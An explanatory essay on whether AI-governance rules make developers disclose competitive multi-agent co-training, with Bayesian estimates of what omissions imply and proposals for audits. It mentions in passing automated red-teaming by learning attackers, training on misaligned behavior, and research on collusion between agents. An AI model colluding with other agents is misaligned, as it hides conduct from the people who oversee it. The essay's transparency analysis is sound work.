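The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's minimum contents. Its purpose, as quoted by PYMNTS, is to increase transparency about training content and to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders. The template covers synthetic data, so a summary might identify a model that wrote training examples,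 but it doesn't require developers to say whether that model was also being trained or what it was rewarded for.

The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must cover the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize. A developer could hardly leave out a large co-training run, and the description of what the model optimizes should reveal a competitive reward if it was central to the design. But a short run might not count as a main design choice. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so the public would not normally see these details.

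California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that covers its intended uses and summarizes their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. These requirements don't include a general account of how they trained the model, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

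| Rule | Who sees the information | Must a developer reveal co-training? | Must it reveal a competitive reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public | No | No |
| EU technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Yes, if it is a main training method | Probably, if it is central to the design |
| California's SB 53 | The public and, for some reports, the state | Only if it matters to a reported risk or incident | Only if it matters to a reported risk or incident |

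A risk report can still reveal facts about training. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including that the company had directly trained on misaligned behavior during a production run. If a developer came to see competitive training as a source of risk, it might have to discuss that training in such a report.

The EU gained the power to penalize companies under its rules in August 2026. According to the law firm REVERA, in *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*, a company that fails to publish its summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives developers a stronger reason to publish the summary, but it still doesn't cover training partners.

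A bill in the US House of Representatives would have the Federal Trade Commission set further disclosure requirements. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* lists measures that include summaries of training data and details of the computing power used, but nothing about other models in the training environment. The bill would exempt fully open-source models.

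### What silence is worth

Suppose a developer is as likely as not to use competitive co-training, so that 100 out of 200 developers use it, and that those that don't use it never mention it. If 30% of the developers that use it mention it, the other 70 say nothing, as do the 100 that don't use it. The chance that a silent developer uses it is then 70/170, or about 41%. If 80% mention it, only 20 of the developers that use it are silent, and the chance falls to 20/120, or about 17%.

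In general, if p is the chance of use before reading the document and m is the chance that a user would mention it, then

chance of use after silence = p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

The starting estimate matters a great deal:

| Chance of use before reading | After silence, if users mention it 30% of the time | After silence, if users mention it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |
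| 80% | 74% | 44% |

These mention rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. But the rate should be much higher for a detailed technical report than for a system card. A technical report explains how the developer built the model, and its authors usually want credit for new methods. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 even gives the reward formula for its orchestrator. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 gives the number of agent tasks of each type, so readers can notice if a type is missing.

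System cards mainly cover abilities, tests and safeguards, and even their training sections can be incomplete. For example, the training section of GPT-6 Astra's system card leaves out the model's adversarial training.

Little could be inferred from what Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out, because the card was short and a fuller report was still to come. Fortune reported that the card was six pages long and that a more detailed technical report would follow. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, about two months later.

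A long report can also leave out the detail that matters. For example, DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash leaves out how the company measured task difficulty. The 80% rate is therefore reasonable only for the parts of training that a report covers in detail.

Omissions from a system card, a launch post and an interview are weaker evidence together than they would be if they were independent, because the same company policy usually governs them all. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that a company uses co-training. If companies that use it had an independent 30% chance of mentioning it in each document, ten omissions would reduce the estimate to about 3%. Suppose instead that half of these companies never mention it, while the other half mention it in 60% of documents. The first omission then lowers the estimate to 41% and the second to 37%, but no number of further omissions can bring it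 below 33%. After the first few, further omissions mostly rule out companies that sometimes mention co-training, and don't help distinguish companies that never mention it from companies that don't use it.

### Why the public record is skewed

Researchers have more reason to write a paper about a new method than about a routine one. A team that co-trains a task-setter and a solver so that they improve each other has a result to publish, while a team that adds another 500 simulated customers to an existing system probably doesn't. Researchers are also less likely to report failures, including failed attempts to scale up a published method. Co-training may therefore make up a larger share of the literature than of developers' actual work, and simulated users a smaller share.

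Companies now sell teams of agents, so "multi-agent" is an attractive marketing label even for a product whose model trained alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer uses co-training. If 30% of developers who use it mention it, and 10% of those who don't appear to mention it because of such marketing, a mention raises the chance of use to only 75%. Silence lowers it to 44%. A description of which model was trained and what it was rewarded for is much stronger evidence than the label.

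Developers probably keep successful methods secret more often than unsuccessful ones, so leaving a method out doesn't show that it was unimportant. For 27 of the index's indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that the company was protecting its competitive advantage. A developer that found co-training to be the main source of its model's abilities would have a strong reason to give the same answer.

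A developer's failure to mention competitive co-training could make it more likely that the developer relies on it heavily. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer doesn't use it, a 25% chance that it uses it a little and a 25% chance that it relies on it heavily. Suppose also that light users mention it 60% of the time and heavy users only 10% of the time. If the developer doesn't mention it, the probability of heavy use rises from 25% to about 27%.

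| Use of competitive co-training | Chance before reading | Chance of silence | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 61% |
| Light | 25% | 40% | 12% |
| Heavy | 25% | 90% | 27% |

A developer's silence lowers the overall chance of use from 50% to 39%, but it slightly raises the chance of heavy use. Silence is therefore little reassurance about heavy use if the developer had good reason to keep a successful method secret. This argument has limits, because employees move between companies and large-scale use is harder to hide. OpenAI also published its work on GPT-Red despite the scale of that training run.

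Inconsistent terminology makes the existing disclosures harder to count. One company may call a learning attacker "self-play" and another "automated red-teaming". "Self-play" can also mean preference training in which two answers never interact. A search for one term will therefore miss some real cases and include some false ones. The index doesn't solve this, because it lets developers divide and name their training stages as they choose.

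Customers don't put much pressure on developers to be clearer about multi-agent training. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on resources and methods as other companies, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about matters such as training data. But a bank choosing a model is more likely to ask whether its developer trained it on pirated books than whether it trained against an opponent that was also learning.

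### The numbers that would settle it

Three disclosures would answer most of the question for a particular model:

- the share of RL rollouts that contained another acting model
- the share of those rollouts in which the other model was also learning
- whether the rewards in them were shared, separate or competitive

The table shows how four invented developers might answer. All four could truthfully advertise "multi-agent reinforcement learning".

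| Main use of other models | Rollouts with another acting model | Share of those in which it also learns | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | 30% | 0% | The trained model's only |
| Frozen subagents | 10% | 0% | The orchestrator's only |
| Attackers that keep learning | 4% | 100% | Mostly competitive |
| Teams of equals | 4% | 50% | Shared |

The developer with simulated customers has by far the highest share of multi-agent rollouts but does no co-training. The developer with learning attackers uses co-training in 4% of all its rollouts, and the one with teams of equals uses it in 2%. Only the reward column shows that one of these last two is training its model to compete and the other to cooperate.

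Developers would need to agree on some definitions, such as whether an opponent counts as learning if they replace it with a newer copy every few weeks. The share of computation would also be useful, because long rollouts use more computation than short ones.

The numbers could also exclude co-training in another run. For example, if OpenAI stored GPT-Red's attacks as text, GPT-5.6 may have been the only acting model in the rollouts that used them. OpenAI could then report a share of zero for those rollouts, even though a co-trained model produced the attacks. A useful disclosure would therefore include whether any training tasks came from a model co-trained elsewhere.

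These numbers would show how much co-training took place, but not how it affected the model's behavior.

### The case against publishing them

Trade secrecy is the most serious objection. In its answers to the index, Google argued that even isolated figures about computation, combined with other information, could help competitors reconstruct its approach. The same could be true of these shares. If a leading developer's share of co-training rose from 2% to 30% in a year, rivals would learn that the method was probably worth copying, without paying for their own experiments.

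That is a good argument against publishing exact figures for every model, but a weaker one against publishing anything. A developer could report whether the share of co-training was zero, under 5%, between 5% and 25%, or higher. Outsiders would learn whether it was a minor or major ingredient, but much less about how to reproduce it. IBM's results show that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. However, IBM has less to lose than the developers of the most capable models, so its example doesn't show that disclosure would do them little harm.

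There are also practical objections to asking developers for a number. Anthropic's answer about "numerous objectives" is frustrating, but a modern training run may well contain thousands of environments with different rewards, and someone would have to classify them all. A company that wanted a low number could also choose a convenient definition of an agent. Classifying the environments should still be manageable, since the developer's software has to specify which models to run in each one and which weights to update.

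Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that disclosure should start with asking who needs the information and what decisions it will inform. Most users don't need to know the exact share of competitive rollouts, but researchers who study collusion between agents could use it to decide what to test, and a regulator could use it to judge whether a company had overlooked a risk.

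### Could auditors see them instead?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has proposed a similar division of information for biological safety tests. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three levels of disclosure, with some results going to the public, some only to trusted experts, and others staying private. For multi-agent training, developers could publish a range and give auditors the exact shares and reward rules, while keeping their code and environments private.

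An auditor could examine a random sample of rollouts instead of the whole training run. If 5% of all rollouts had competitive rewards, a sample of 1,000 would usually put the share between 3.6% and 6.4%. The auditor could look for rarer cases with a sample of 300, which would have only about a 5% chance of missing competitive rewards entirely if 1% of all rollouts had them. It would be harder to make sure that the developer has supplied complete records and hasn't removed awkward ones before the auditor draws the sample.

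*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights or infrastructure. One approach they discussed is recomputation, in which a checker repeats part of a calculation to see whether it gives the recorded result. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its co-training share was below 5% without showing anyone the rollouts, though this would be far harder for a frontier training run than for a small calculation.

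Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the evaluator Transluce accepts no funding that gives a funder editorial control, and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. In 2025, none of its revenue came directly from AI developers as organizations, but 38% came from donations by OpenAI and Anthropic employees. These donations don't show that its findings are biased, but they do show how hard it can be for an evaluator in this small field to avoid financial ties to people at the companies it evaluates, and why it should publish those ties.

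The AI Office can already request documentation of training methods for models sold in Europe, so it could start without any new technology. But if it keeps the answer confidential, other researchers will learn nothing from it. An audit would add to public knowledge only if the developer agreed, or was legally required, to let the auditor publish at least the range and the type of reward.
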